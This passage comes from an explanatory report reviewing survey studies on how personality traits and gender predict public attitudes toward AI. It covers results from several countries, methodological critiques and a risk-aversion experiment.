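These traits overlap, which makes the coefficients harder to interpret. Agreeable people scored lower on neuroticism (r = -0.53), Machiavellianism and psychopathy (r = -0.50 for both). People who scored higher on psychopathy had slightly more negative attitudes to AI (r = -0.12), the opposite of what Stein and colleagues had predicted. But they also tended to be less agreeable, and the association nearly disappeared when the other traits were held constant. These data give no evidence that AI enthusiasts are unusually ruthless.

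Stein and colleagues suggest that trust explains both of their main findings: agreeable people give developers the benefit of the doubt, and people with a conspiracy mentality distrust them. But if both traits reflected the same kind of trust, adding conspiracy mentality to the regression should have shrunk the coefficient for agreeableness. Instead it rose slightly, from 0.25 to 0.27. Perhaps trusting the people around you is quite different from trusting governments and corporations. Or perhaps agreeable people like AI because they tend to be optimists, which Stein and colleagues also mention. The study did not measure trust or optimism directly, so it can't show which explanation is right.

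The conspiracy result can also be read more charitably, because the measure picks up some ordinary distrust of institutions along with credulity. Governments and companies do sometimes hide important things, so believing that they do is not far-fetched. Stein and colleagues warn against assuming that objections to AI are unjustified.

### What a correlation of 0.22 means for one person

Before any adjustment for other traits, agreeableness correlated with liking AI at 0.22. Suppose that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The chance that a person above the median on one is also above the median on the other is then

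1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. When r is 0, this comes to 50%, which is a coin toss. When r is 0.22, the arcsine is 0.222, and dividing it by π gives 0.071, so the chance is about 57%. Of 100 people in the more agreeable half of the population, about 57 would like AI more than the median person does, and 43 would like it less.

The correlation for conspiracy mentality was equally strong but negative (r = -0.22), so a person above the median in conspiracy mentality has about a 43% chance of being above the median in liking AI.

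Extreme scores predict attitudes to AI a little better than moderate ones. Someone two standard deviations above average in agreeableness, which is higher than about 98% of people, would have about a 67% chance of liking AI more than the median person does.

With 298 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.33, which would put the chance for someone in the more agreeable half between 53% and 61%. Both questionnaires were fairly reliable, so correcting for measurement error raises the correlation only to about 0.25 and the chance to 58%. Even at the higher estimates, agreeableness is a poor predictor of what someone thinks of AI.

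### The same traits in other countries

Researchers elsewhere have asked similar questions, with less consistent results. The largest of these studies to use a general questionnaire comes from Japan. In *GAAIS-J*, Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025) translated the GAAIS, the 20-item scale that measures attitudes to AI's benefits and drawbacks separately, and analysed responses from 3,689 adults surveyed online in March 2025. In *What Does the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence Depend On?*, Talik (2025) used data from 1,024 adults surveyed by a research company in Poland in December 2023, and analysed 922 of the responses after removing outliers. He used the AIAS-4, a four-item scale about AI's effect on people's lives, work and humanity.

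A comparison of Germany and China used the ATAI, which gives one score for accepting AI and another for fearing it. The 367 Germans were adults of all ages, while most of the 879 Chinese participants were undergraduates. *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* covers 253 Chinese students.

The next table gives simple correlations between each trait and a favourable attitude to AI. A positive number means that people who scored higher on the trait liked AI more, or were more forgiving of its drawbacks. Statistically significant correlations are in bold.

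| Sample and attitude score | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 298 (overall attitude) | **0.14** | 0.08 | 0.04 | **0.22** | -0.07 |
| Turkey, 350 (benefits) | **0.23** | 0.10 | **0.12** | 0.04 | -0.09 |
| Turkey, same people (forgiving drawbacks) | **0.13** | **0.23** | **0.16** | **0.21** | **-0.22** |
| Germany, 367 (acceptance) | -0.06 | -0.03 | -0.06 | -0.07 | -0.04 |
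| China, 879 (acceptance) | **0.19** | **0.12** | **0.09** | **0.17** | **-0.09** |
| Chinese medical students, 253 (positive attitudes) | **0.37** | **-0.21** | -0.03 | **0.19** | -0.04 |
| Japan, 3,689 (benefits) | **0.30** | **0.30** | **0.09** | **0.21** | **-0.17** |
| Poland, 922 (overall attitude) | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 | -0.03 | **-0.11** |

Neuroticism is the only trait whose correlation has the same sign in every row; it is always negative, but weak in most rows. Agreeable people liked AI more in most of the samples, but not in Germany or Poland. Openness has the largest correlations, but they are also among the most variable, from -0.06 in Germany to 0.37 among the Chinese medical students. The average correlation across the seven samples, weighted equally and with the two Turkish rows counted as one, is about 0.17 for openness, 0.12 for agreeableness, -0.10 for neuroticism, 0.06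 for conscientiousness and 0.05 for extraversion. These averages are crude, since the scales differ and the samples are far from random, but they give a fair idea of the size of the effects.

The table leaves out the Japanese scores for AI's drawbacks because they are hard to interpret. People who scored higher on that half of the questionnaire reported less distrust of AI (a rank correlation of -0.37), although people who dwell on AI's drawbacks should report more.

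Two more studies don't fit neatly into the table because they divide attitudes into more parts. *Who Likes Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a survey of 1,530 South Korean adults, separated positive emotions, negative emotions, beliefs about how sociable AI is and beliefs about how well it works. Agreeable people reported more positive and more negative emotions about AI, and thought it more sociable and more capable. Conscientious people felt less negative about AI and thought it worked well, but considered it less sociable. The most consistent predictor was keenness to try new information technology, which is not a Big Five trait and would be expected to predict attitudes to AI, since AI is such a technology. People who described themselves as keen were more favourable on all four measures.

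The other study, *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* (Rahman, AlShakhsi and colleagues, 2025), gave scenarios to 316 people in the UK and 323 Arab participants. Agreeable people had more favourable attitudes in both groups, and neurotic people were more fearful. Openness mattered more in the UK and conscientiousness more in the Arab sample. People with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, were more accepting of AI, as were people who believe that their own actions determine what happens to them. Whether a scenario let users choose an alternative to AI made little difference, although the psychometric theory of risk suggests that people mind a risk more when they can't avoid it. Personality mattered less than Rahman and colleagues had expected.

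### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from treating different attitudes as one. In the German sample, more neurotic people were about as accepting of AI as others (r = -0.04) but somewhat more afraid of it (r = 0.14). The correlation with fear was also 0.14 in the Chinese sample. Neuroticism seems more connected with fear of AI than with dislike of it. If so, a single score for overall attitude, like the ATTARI-12's, will tend to miss part of the connection.

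The American sample was also too small to rule out a weak effect. With 298 people, the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1 is only about 40%. The observed correlation for neuroticism was -0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.18 to 0.04. That range includes Talik's figure of -0.11, so the American and Polish results don't really conflict, even though only the Polish one was statistically significant.

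A trait's link to attitudes also depends on which other predictors are in the analysis. The Turkish study, *The Roles of Personality Traits, AI Anxiety, and Demographic Factors*, first found that more open people were more positive about AI's benefits (β = 0.15) and that more emotionally stable people were more forgiving of its drawbacks (β = 0.13). Neither link was significant once the analysis included the four kinds of AI anxiety, but more agreeable people were still more forgiving of AI's drawbacks (β = 0.12). The Big Five explained 8% of the variation in attitudes to drawbacks beyond demographics and computer knowledge, and AI anxiety explained another 20%.

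AI anxiety predicts attitudes to AI better than temperament does, but it may not be the deeper cause. If neurotic people dislike AI because it makes them anxious, holding anxiety constant would hide the effect of neuroticism, even though neuroticism led to the anxiety. Anxiety about humanlike machines also does little to explain why people take a negative view of AI's drawbacks, because the two questionnaires measure nearly the same thing.

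Other differences are harder to explain. More conscientious people liked AI more in Japan (a correlation of 0.30), but they liked it less among the Chinese medical students (-0.21). National culture can't fully explain this, because the correlation was 0.12 in the larger Chinese sample, which was also mostly students. The gap between the two Chinese samples is too large to be due to chance. The medical students may have been thinking of AI that makes diagnoses, which gives a careful person more to worry about, while the other students may have been thinking of the assistants on their phones.

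Extraversion is no more consistent. Talik reports that Schepman and Rodway (2023), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, found that introverts in the UK had more positive attitudes to AI. The Korean extraverts also felt more negative about AI and thought it worked less well. But extraverts were slightly more favourable in Japan, Turkey and the larger Chinese sample. Przyborowska, in *Big Five personality traits, attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, found the same among 429 university students of foreign languages.

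The timing of the studies may also matter. Researchers collected the Korean, Turkish, German and larger Chinese samples before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when "AI" brought to mind voice assistants, robots and films. People high in openness were therefore curious about something different in 2021 than in 2025.

Papers also disagree about what earlier work with the GAAIS found on conscientiousness. Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues cite that work as linking conscientiousness to negative attitudes, while Talik and the Turkish researchers describe Schepman and Rodway's conscientious participants as more favourable to AI. The GAAIS reverses its scores for drawbacks, so a higher score means a more favourable attitude, which is easy to forget. The first account looks like a misreading of these reversed scores, and it led to a hypothesis that conscientious people would dislike AI.

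### Chance findings and answering habits

Testing several traits against several attitudes produces some significant correlations by chance. The German and Chinese researchers tested five traits against two scores in two countries, which gave 20 correlations. If no trait had mattered, about one of the 20 would still have been significant. In the German sample, only the correlation between neuroticism and fear was significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. By itself it would be weak evidence, but it is more believable because the researchers had predicted it and the Chinese correlation was the same size. In the Chinese sample, nine of the ten correlations were significant and remained so after correction, which is far too many to be a coincidence.

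A more awkward problem is that all of these studies measured personality and opinion of AI in the same questionnaire. Some people give favourable answers about everything, so they say that they are imaginative, hardworking, kind and calm, and also that AI is a good thing, even if none of these traits influenced their view of AI. The Japanese results look rather like this. The three traits that most people would like more of each correlated with liking AI at between 0.2 and 0.3, and the trait that most would like less of correlated negatively.

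The Polish results are mixed on this point. Talik measured "positive orientation", a combination of optimism, life satisfaction and self-esteem, and it correlated more strongly with liking AI (r = 0.15) than any of the Big Five did. That supports the idea of a general tendency to see things in a good light. But self-esteem alone was unrelated to liking AI (r = -0.01), which counts against simple self-flattery as the explanation. Trait anxiety was also unrelated (r = -0.01). This counts against the theory that neurotic people dislike AI because they are sensitive to threats, since anxiety is the part of neuroticism that should matter most if the theory is right.

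Talik checked for shared questionnaire bias using a common test of whether one factor accounts for most of the variation in all the answers. The largest factor accounted for 26%, below the usual limit of 40%. This result rules out an overwhelming bias, but a much smaller one could still produce correlations of 0.1 or 0.15.

The American result for agreeableness is more convincing than most. Because the ATTARI-12 balances statements for and against AI, people who agree with whatever they read will score near the middle instead of looking like enthusiasts. The balance doesn't correct for people who are positive about everything, though that tendency could itself be considered a temperament. Personality ratings by friends, or personality scores collected years before anyone asked about AI, would provide a much stronger test.

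Temperament may, however, matter somewhat more than the table suggests, because these studies measured it crudely. The Japanese, Polish and Turkish researchers all used the same kind of ten-item personality inventory. In Turkey, the two agreeableness items were so unreliable that correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation between agreeableness and forgiving AI's drawbacks from 0.21 to about 0.32. Even at 0.32, someone in the more agreeable half of the population would have only a 60% chance of being in the more forgiving half.

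Broad personality traits may also be poorly suited to explaining general attitudes to AI. In *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, Chinese medical students who were more neurotic worried more about data privacy and security, while those who were more agreeable worried less that AI would make care less humane. Both links were weak, but they fit the proposed mechanisms well. Questions about specific fears may reveal more about the role of temperament than questions about whether people like AI.

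### Danger to humanity and limits on development

Nearly all of this evidence is about liking AI or feeling uneasy about it. The German and Chinese fear score comes a little closer to existential risk, since one of its three items is about AI destroying humankind. The other two are about fear in general and job losses, and the score's correlation of 0.14 with neuroticism could come from any of the three.

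Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, surveyed 472 Serbian adults (72% women, average age 25) about ChatGPT. One of the study's four scores measured how much people saw ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. The study measured personality with the HEXACO model, which has five traits that resemble the Big Five and a sixth, honesty-humility, that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty.

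Extraverted women saw less danger in ChatGPT (β = -0.17), but extraversion was not significantly linked to perceived danger among men (β = 0.07). None of the other five traits predicted the danger score by itself in either sex. Women who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for order, tradition and obedience, saw somewhat more danger (β = 0.13). The strongest predictor by far was a negative attitude to AI in general, with a β of about 0.5 in both sexes. The other coefficients are adjusted for that attitude. Women who were more positive about AI's benefits also saw slightly more danger (β = 0.12).

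The extraversion finding is fragile. The researchers, who call their analysis exploratory, started with every possible path from predictors to outcomes and deleted the non-significant ones, which tends to exaggerate those that remain. The six personality scales were also unreliable, with alphas of 0.29 to 0.59, well below the usual 0.7. The link with extraversion did not reappear in their second study, of 117 Serbians and 112 Germans, although those samples were small and the main analysis combined men and women. The researchers had predicted that extraverts would be more hostile to AI. When some turned out to be less worried, they suggested that extraverts find ChatGPT exciting and socially useful. That may be true, but they could also have used extraversion to explain the opposite result, so it is a weak explanation.

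Even a solid finding about attitudes to current AI would be limited evidence about fears of extinction, because people who warn about extinction mostly have future systems in mind. Someone could think ChatGPT harmless and still fear later systems.

The nearest thing to evidence on how fast people want AI to develop is a national survey in New Zealand. *New Zealanders respond to strict regulation of artificial intelligence* reports about 48,000 responses to a question on support for strict regulation limiting the development and use of AI. People higher in agreeableness, neuroticism or honesty-humility were more supportive, and those higher in openness were less so. In a sample this large, even tiny correlations are statistically significant, so the results are better evidence for the direction of these links than for their strength. A person might also support strict limits on how companies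 use AI without wanting its development to slow down.

Three of the four links are what one would expect. Neurotic people like AI less and want it restricted, open people tend to like it more and want it left alone, and modest, fair-minded people may want protection for others. Agreeableness is the exception. In most of the countries in the table, agreeable people had warmer feelings about AI, yet in New Zealand they were more in favour of strict regulation. New Zealanders may simply be different, or the same trusting and considerate outlook could make people favour both a technology and rules that protect others from it. In the second case, researchers can't infer who opposes restrictions on AI from who likes it.

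Findings about the public also may not apply to the small groups who argue about AI for a living. Even if a survey found that AI safety researchers, or members of the effective altruism movement (which tries to use evidence to do the most good), were unusually open and introverted, this would not show that openness or introversion makes people fear AI. Research attracts people with particular personalities whatever the subject, and community members who fill in a long personality questionnaire may differ from those who ignore it. A fair study would compare safety researchers with equally technical people who work on AI and aren't worried about it, and would recruit both groups in the same way.

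## How large the gender gap is, and where it shrinks or reverses

Gender is far easier to study than personality because pollsters record it in nearly every survey. In American and British polls, women are more negative about AI than men, typically by about 10 percentage points. The gap is much wider on some questions than on others, and it disappears on a few.

### Equal use, unequal enthusiasm

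In 2024, 39% of American men and 28% of women told Pew Research Center that they had used an AI chatbot. By February 2026, when Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from its random panel, the figures were 50% and 47%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Unlike the 2026 version, the 2024 question went only to people who had heard of chatbots. That change seems unlikely to explain why the figure rose by 19 points for women and only 11 for men, so most of the narrowing is probably real.

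Men still use chatbots more heavily. In the 2026 survey, 27% of men and 20% of women used them every day, and 35% of men and 25% of women said chatbots helped their productivity. Equal shares of men and women used ChatGPT (44%), but men were more likely to use Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude. In June 2025, YouGov found that 19% of men and 7% of women had used AI to help them write computer code.

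Men and women still differ more in their attitudes to AI than in their use of it. The table combines the February survey's results on the pace of AI with results from Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) on AI's expected effects over the next 20 years.

| View | Men | Women | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will affect society positively | 22% | 11% | 11 |
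| AI will affect society negatively | 36% | 43% | 7 |
| AI will affect me positively | 29% | 17% | 12 |
| AI will affect me negatively | 27% | 33% | 6 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 58% | 68% | 10 |
| AI is advancing at about the right pace | 23% | 14% | 9 |
| AI is advancing too slowly | 3% | 1% | 2 |

Women are somewhat more pessimistic about AI than men, but the larger difference is that fewer of them are optimistic. Women were half as likely as men to expect AI to be good for society, and about a fifth more likely to expect it to be bad. Many women expected an equal mix of good and bad, or weren't sure.

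Differences in use can no longer explain much of this gap. If chatbot users were 30 points more likely than non-users to expect AI to benefit them personally, a 3-point difference in use would produce a gap of about 1 point between men and women. The 7-point difference in daily use would produce a gap of about 2 points, compared with the actual gap of 12.

### Health care, jobs and daily life

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 randomly selected American adults by telephone, asking enough questions to compare the gender gap across topics. The next table shows how answers differed by gender, party, education and age, in percentage points. A positive number means that women, Democrats, people without a four-year college degree or Generation Z (born 1997–2008) gave the answer more often than men, Republicans, graduates or baby boomers (born 1946–1964).

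| Answer | Women minus men | Democrats minus Republicans | No degree minus degree | Generation Z minus baby boomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 14 | 11 | -9 | -4 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 12 | 7 | 7 | -3 |
| More harm than good in health care | 17 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| More harm than good in education | 10 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 9 | 17 | -5 | 15 |
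| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will make my job obsolete | 16 | -2 | 0 | -9 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 3 | 29 | -9 | 4 |
| Businesses are not transparent enough about using AI | 1 | 17 | -7 | 1 |

Given the poll's margin of error, a gender difference of less than about 7 points could easily be due to chance. The threshold is higher for comparisons between smaller groups and for the question about people's own jobs, which only the 800 employed respondents answered.

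Men and women disagreed most about health care, where 53% of women expected AI to do more harm than good and 51% of men expected more good than harm. The gap was almost as wide in concern about people's own jobs (39% of employed women and 23% of employed men). Nearly all of that difference was in the share who were "somewhat concerned" (28% of women and 14% of men), as similar shares were "very concerned" (11% and 9%). The gap was smaller on whether AI would reduce the number of jobs in general, which 74% of women and 65% of men expected.

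On several other questions there was hardly any gap. Women were about as likely as men to say that they could hardly ever trust information from AI (27% of both) and that they would refuse a job with an AI supervisor (81% and 80%). Although women were considerably more concerned about AI, they were barely more likely to want the government to do more about it (75% and 72%). Support could have gone higher, since 88% of Democrats gave the same answer. A group that is more worried about AI therefore doesn't necessarily want stricter rules.

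### Compared with party, education and age

Party divides Americans more than gender does on questions about public policy or the whole economy. The partisan gap on regulation was 29 points, compared with a gender gap of 3, and on jobs it was 17 points, compared with 9. Party also divides them more on the pace of AI development. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC in September 2026 that AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points, compared with 10 between women and men in February. YouGov's September poll found a similar partisan gap on whether the risks of AI are "very serious" (53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans).

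The gender gap is larger than the partisan gap on questions about people's own lives. This seems to be because the partisan gap shrinks on these questions, while the gender gap stays about the same. Republicans were about as concerned as Democrats that AI would make their own jobs obsolete, and the parties differed by only 7 points on a question about daily life. In the February survey, men and women differed about as much on AI's effect on society as on its effect on themselves.

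Education has no consistent effect. Graduates were more likely than non-graduates to be concerned about AI, but less likely to think it would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The differences by income are clearer. Among people in households earning under $50,000, 60% expected more harm than good in daily life, compared with 41% in households earning over $200,000. The figures for health care were 54% and 29%. Both gaps are wider than the gender gap on the same question, although the richest group is small, so its figures are uncertain.

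General concern about AI varied little with age. Young people differed mainly on jobs, where 81% of Generation Z expected AI to reduce opportunities. The age gap on other questions may widen, because Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that concern among young adults has kept rising.

### British students

The British gap looks much like the American one. In April 2026, the research firm Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). It found that 18% of women and 30% of men agreed that AI was positive for humanity, while 44% of women and 35% of men disagreed. As in the United States, the gender gap was larger in positive views (12 points) than in negative ones (9 points).

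The researchers also surveyed 1,000 university students, who were much more positive about AI than the public. The gap between men and women was at least as wide among the students, even though their youth, education and familiarity with AI might be expected to narrow it.

| Agree that... | Men, general public | Women, general public | Male students | Female students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is positive for humanity | 30% | 18% | 52% | 38% |
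| AI is positive for the UK | 33% | 23% | 58% | 39% |
| AI will improve my life | 32% | 22% | 57% | 40% |

Female students were more positive than men in the general public on all three statements, so being a student predicted attitudes at least as well as gender did. But these results give no reason to expect the gap to close as today's students replace older generations.

Mothers also worry more than fathers about how AI will affect their children's careers. Among parents of children under 30, 56% of mothers and 43% of fathers were worried, while 9% of mothers and 22% of fathers were excited. Fathers of children aged 11 to 29 were also more likely than mothers to have encouraged their children to learn to use AI tools (39% and 23%).

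### A large gap in Italy that anxiety narrows

Psychologists report average scores instead of percentages, so comparing their results with polls requires a conversion. In the Quinnipiac poll, 61% of women and 49% of men expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average woman was about 0.3 standard deviations more negative than the average man, and a randomly chosen woman would be more negative than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time. This gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15, so gender predicts attitudes to AI about as weakly as the more predictive personality traits do.

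*Gender differences in artificial intelligence* (Russo, Romano and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 335 adults, nearly all Italian, found a gap almost twice as large. On the GAAIS statements about AI's benefits, scored from 1 to 5, women averaged 2.97 and men 3.40, a difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations. Women scored higher than men on the AI Anxiety Scale (4.00 and 3.52 out of 7), and reported using AI less and knowing less about it. This was a convenience sample with an average age of 30, so the size of the gap may not be typical of Italy.

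Russo and colleagues then tested whether the gender gap in positive attitudes depended on how anxious people were. They used a regression that let the slope for anxiety differ by gender, and controlled for age, use of AI and self-rated knowledge. For each extra point of anxiety, positive attitudes were 0.27 points lower among men, but only 0.13 points lower among women. Their coefficients imply that men were about 0.4 points more positive than women when anxiety was one standard deviation below average, and that the gap was close to zero when anxiety was one standard deviation above average.

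The gap narrows because very anxious men are much less positive about AI than calm men, while anxious women are less positive than calm women by a smaller margin. The result needs replication, since the confidence interval for the interaction ran from 0.02 to 0.26 and only just excluded zero. It is also a correlation, so it can't show that making men anxious would turn them against AI.

### Nine kinds of anxiety in Türkiye

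*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025), a larger study, found that men scored higher than women on two kinds of AI anxiety. It surveyed 1,151 adults in Türkiye between July and October 2024, using mailing lists, social media and paper questionnaires. Participants answered 63 items on nine scales, each scored from 1 to 5. Seven scales measured fears or misgivings, and the other two measured confidence with technology and willingness to learn about AI. There was no significant gender difference on four of the nine scales, including general anxiety about AI. The table shows the other five.

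| Scale | Men | Women | p-value | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technoparanoia (fear of surveillance, control or misuse) | 3.27 | 3.49 | under 0.001 | yes |
| Willingness to learn about AI | 3.94 | 4.10 | 0.001 | yes |
| Anxiety about interacting with AI | 2.91 | 2.70 | 0.003 | yes |
| Anxiety about AI replacing jobs | 2.95 | 2.83 | 0.039 | no |
| Fear of an AI revolt | 2.95 | 3.10 | 0.040 | no |

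Uğur and Dursun corrected for the number of tests with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that loosens at each step. The smallest must be below 0.05 divided by 9, the next below 0.05 divided by 8, and so on until one fails. Job-replacement anxiety came fourth, and its p-value of 0.039 was above the limit of 0.05 divided by 6, or about 0.008. The method therefore treats that result and all those further down the list, including fear of an AI revolt, as not significant.

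After the correction, the only remaining reversal is that men felt slightly more uncomfortable interacting with AI. The evidence that men worry more about jobs is weak and conflicts with the Quinnipiac result that employed women were much more concerned about their own jobs than employed men. However, the two measures aren't equivalent, because the Turkish scale included statements about widespread job losses and just over half of the participants in the Turkish study had no job.

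Other results from this study give reason for some caution. People who were more anxious about AI were also much more willing to learn about it (r = 0.61), which may mean that some participants agreed with most statements regardless of content. In a later regression controlling for age, marital status, employment and AI use, women were somewhat more anxious in general (β = 0.13), but some of the published regression statistics are inconsistent with one another. For example, with ten predictors and 1,151 people, the reported R² of 0.51 would require an F statistic of about 120, but the paper reports 46.

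### Samples that show no gap

A few questionnaire studies found no gender gap. Stein and colleagues found none among their American online workers, and Russo and colleagues cite the Turkish study that adapted the GAAIS as also finding none. These findings don't necessarily contradict the polls. With their sample, Stein and colleagues had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.25 standard deviations. The gap may also be smaller among online workers than among the public, if the work attracts men and women who are similarly comfortable with technology.

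Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, does report a gap in an online sample, a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 to 4, and women scored on average about a quarter of a point higher than otherwise similar men. The analysis also included age, education, income, politics, spirituality and self-rated knowledge of AI, but only gender and spirituality had a noticeable link to overall concern. Together, the characteristics explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people.

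### Extinction and loss of control

There is much less evidence on how men and women differ over existential risk. The Turkish questions about an AI revolt come fairly close to that topic, since one was about AI acting against human control. Women scored about 0.12 standard deviations higher than men on these questions, less than half the gap on daily life in the Quinnipiac poll, and the difference may be due to chance. In the Clearer Thinking survey, women were more concerned than men about autonomous weapons (r = 0.17), but Travis M. found no noteworthy gender difference in concern about humans ceding more and more control to AI.

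Neither study measured fear of extinction itself, so they can't settle whether the gender gap is wider for extinction than for jobs or daily life, though they give no sign that it is. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports an ideological gap on extinction, with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival, so even a wide gender gap would leave most men concerned. If men and women differed by 17 points on this question, as they did on health care, about 65% of men and 82% of women would have been concerned.

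## Why women are more wary: caution, exposure, or concern about social harm

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why women are more wary of AI than men, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Proposed cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | Women dislike uncertain outcomes more than men do | Equally cautious men and women hold similar views, and the gap closes when the outcome is certain |
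| Exposure | AI is more likely to harm women, for example by taking over the jobs they hold | Men and women who have equally much to lose hold similar views |
| Concern about social harm | Women give more weight to harm that falls on other people | The gap remains when neither men nor women stand to lose anything themselves |
| Social position | A minority of white men see little danger in anything | Most men hold much the same views as women, and non-white men and women barely differ |

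### Why ignorance is a poor explanation

Women report knowing less about AI than men do, which Russo and colleagues attribute partly to stereotypes that discourage women from technical fields. Knowing less would be a simpler explanation for women's wariness, but then the gap between women and men should mostly disappear among people with a scientific education.

Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic (1997), in *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, surveyed randomly chosen members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico about nuclear technology. The women saw substantially more risk than the men, and neither scientific training nor attitudes to nature and technology explained the difference. Life scientists also saw more risk than physical scientists, regardless of gender.

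The study can't rule out differences in specialist knowledge, since a biologist is not an expert on reactors, but it does make a general lack of scientific understanding an unlikely cause. The British student survey suggests the same for AI, because the gender gap was at least as wide among university students as among the public.

### A sure $1,000 or a coin toss for $2,000

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues ran the most direct test of caution and exposure. They presented early results in a conference paper, *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, and published the full study in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026. Their earlier work, described by the University of Oxford, compared men's and women's attitudes to workplace automation and AI in ten advanced economies. Women were consistently more sceptical, but Magistro told Caltech that the team could not fully explain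 why.

The Brighter Side's *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* reports that the new study surveyed 3,049 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023, using an opt-in YouGov panel. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that the risks of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. After adjustment for age, education and country, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. Both averages were just below the midpoint of 5, so women were on average closer to neutral than to alarmed.

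To measure risk aversion, the researchers asked participants to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. The two options are worth the same on average, so taking the guaranteed money suggests a dislike of risk. More women than men took it, among both graduates and non-graduates.

Men and women who chose the gamble gave similar ratings of AI's risks. The gender gap appeared only among those who chose the guaranteed money. Caution therefore seems to matter, but not just because more women are cautious. If that were the only reason, cautious men and cautious women would also have given similar ratings.

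Even if more women than men avoid gambles, that difference can explain only a small part of the gap in how they rate AI's risks. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of women and 60% of men take the guaranteed money, and that people who take it rate AI's risks one point higher than people who gamble. The larger share of cautious women would raise the female average by only 0.1 points relative to the male average, about a fifth of the actual gap.

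The measure of caution is also crude. Someone who is slightly cautious takes the $1,000, and so does someone who can't bear any risk. If the women who took it were more cautious than the men who took it, the women would still be more wary of AI, even if caution were the only cause of the difference. A series of gambles with different odds and prizes would distinguish degrees of caution and show whether this happened.

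### "11% higher" is not "11% more likely"

Northeastern Global News, published by Magistro's university, misreported the main result in *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026), saying that women were about 11% more likely than men to think AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Euronews (2026) and WIA Report's *Gender Differences in AI Skepticism Connected to Risk-Aversion in Women* (2026) repeated the error.

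The 11% comes from dividing the women's average score by the men's (4.87 / 4.38 = 1.11). "11% more likely" would mean that the share of women who held the view was 11% larger than the share of men, for example 55.5% of women and 50% of men. Those shares can't be calculated from the averages, because different sets of answers can produce the same average.

"11% higher" is an awkward way to describe a rating because the percentage depends on how the researchers numbered the scale. If the scale had run from 1 to 11, the same answers would have averaged 5.87 for women and 5.38 for men, a difference of 9%. It is clearer to say that women scored about half a point higher on an 11-point scale. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is a guess, the gap would be 0.2 standard deviations, and a randomly chosen woman would rate AI as riskier than a randomly chosen man would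 about 56% of the time.

The researchers found that the gender gap in attitudes to AI is about as large as the gap in attitudes to international trade, which women also tend to view more warily than men. This suggests that part of the explanation may have nothing to do with AI.

### When the job gains are certain

The study also included a preregistered experiment in which participants read about a company considering generative AI. The researchers randomly varied the stated chance, from 30% to 100%, that the technology would create more jobs at the company than it destroyed. Participants then rated their support for the company's plan on a five-point scale.

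When the gain was certain, men and women supported the plan about equally. As the chance of a gain fell, women's support fell faster than men's. At a 30% chance, support averaged 2.63 among women and 2.98 among men. Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty".

Because assignment was random, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation. It shows that bad odds reduce women's support for AI at work more than men's. It also counts against the idea that women simply dislike AI, because then they would have been less supportive even when the jobs were guaranteed.

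It is less clear whether uncertainty was the reason. Reducing the chance of a job gain from 100% to 30% makes the outcome both less certain and worse, so someone who cares a lot about jobs but doesn't mind uncertainty would also become less enthusiastic. Women's support may have fallen faster because they dislike uncertainty, because they expected to be among those who lost their jobs, or because they cared more about the people who would.

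Extending the experiment to a 0% chance would help separate these possibilities, because participants would then know that the company would not gain jobs. If women dislike uncertainty more than men do, the gap between women and men should be widest at intermediate chances and narrow again as failure becomes certain. If women care more about jobs, the gap should be widest at 0%.

Borwein and colleagues also found in the experiment that women's support for government intervention rose as the benefits became more uncertain, while men's hardly changed, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*. This appears to conflict with the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, in which women were barely more likely than men to want the government to do more about AI. But the poll asked about AI in general, while the experiment described one company and gave the odds. Women may be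 more willing to support intervention when presented with a specific threat to jobs.

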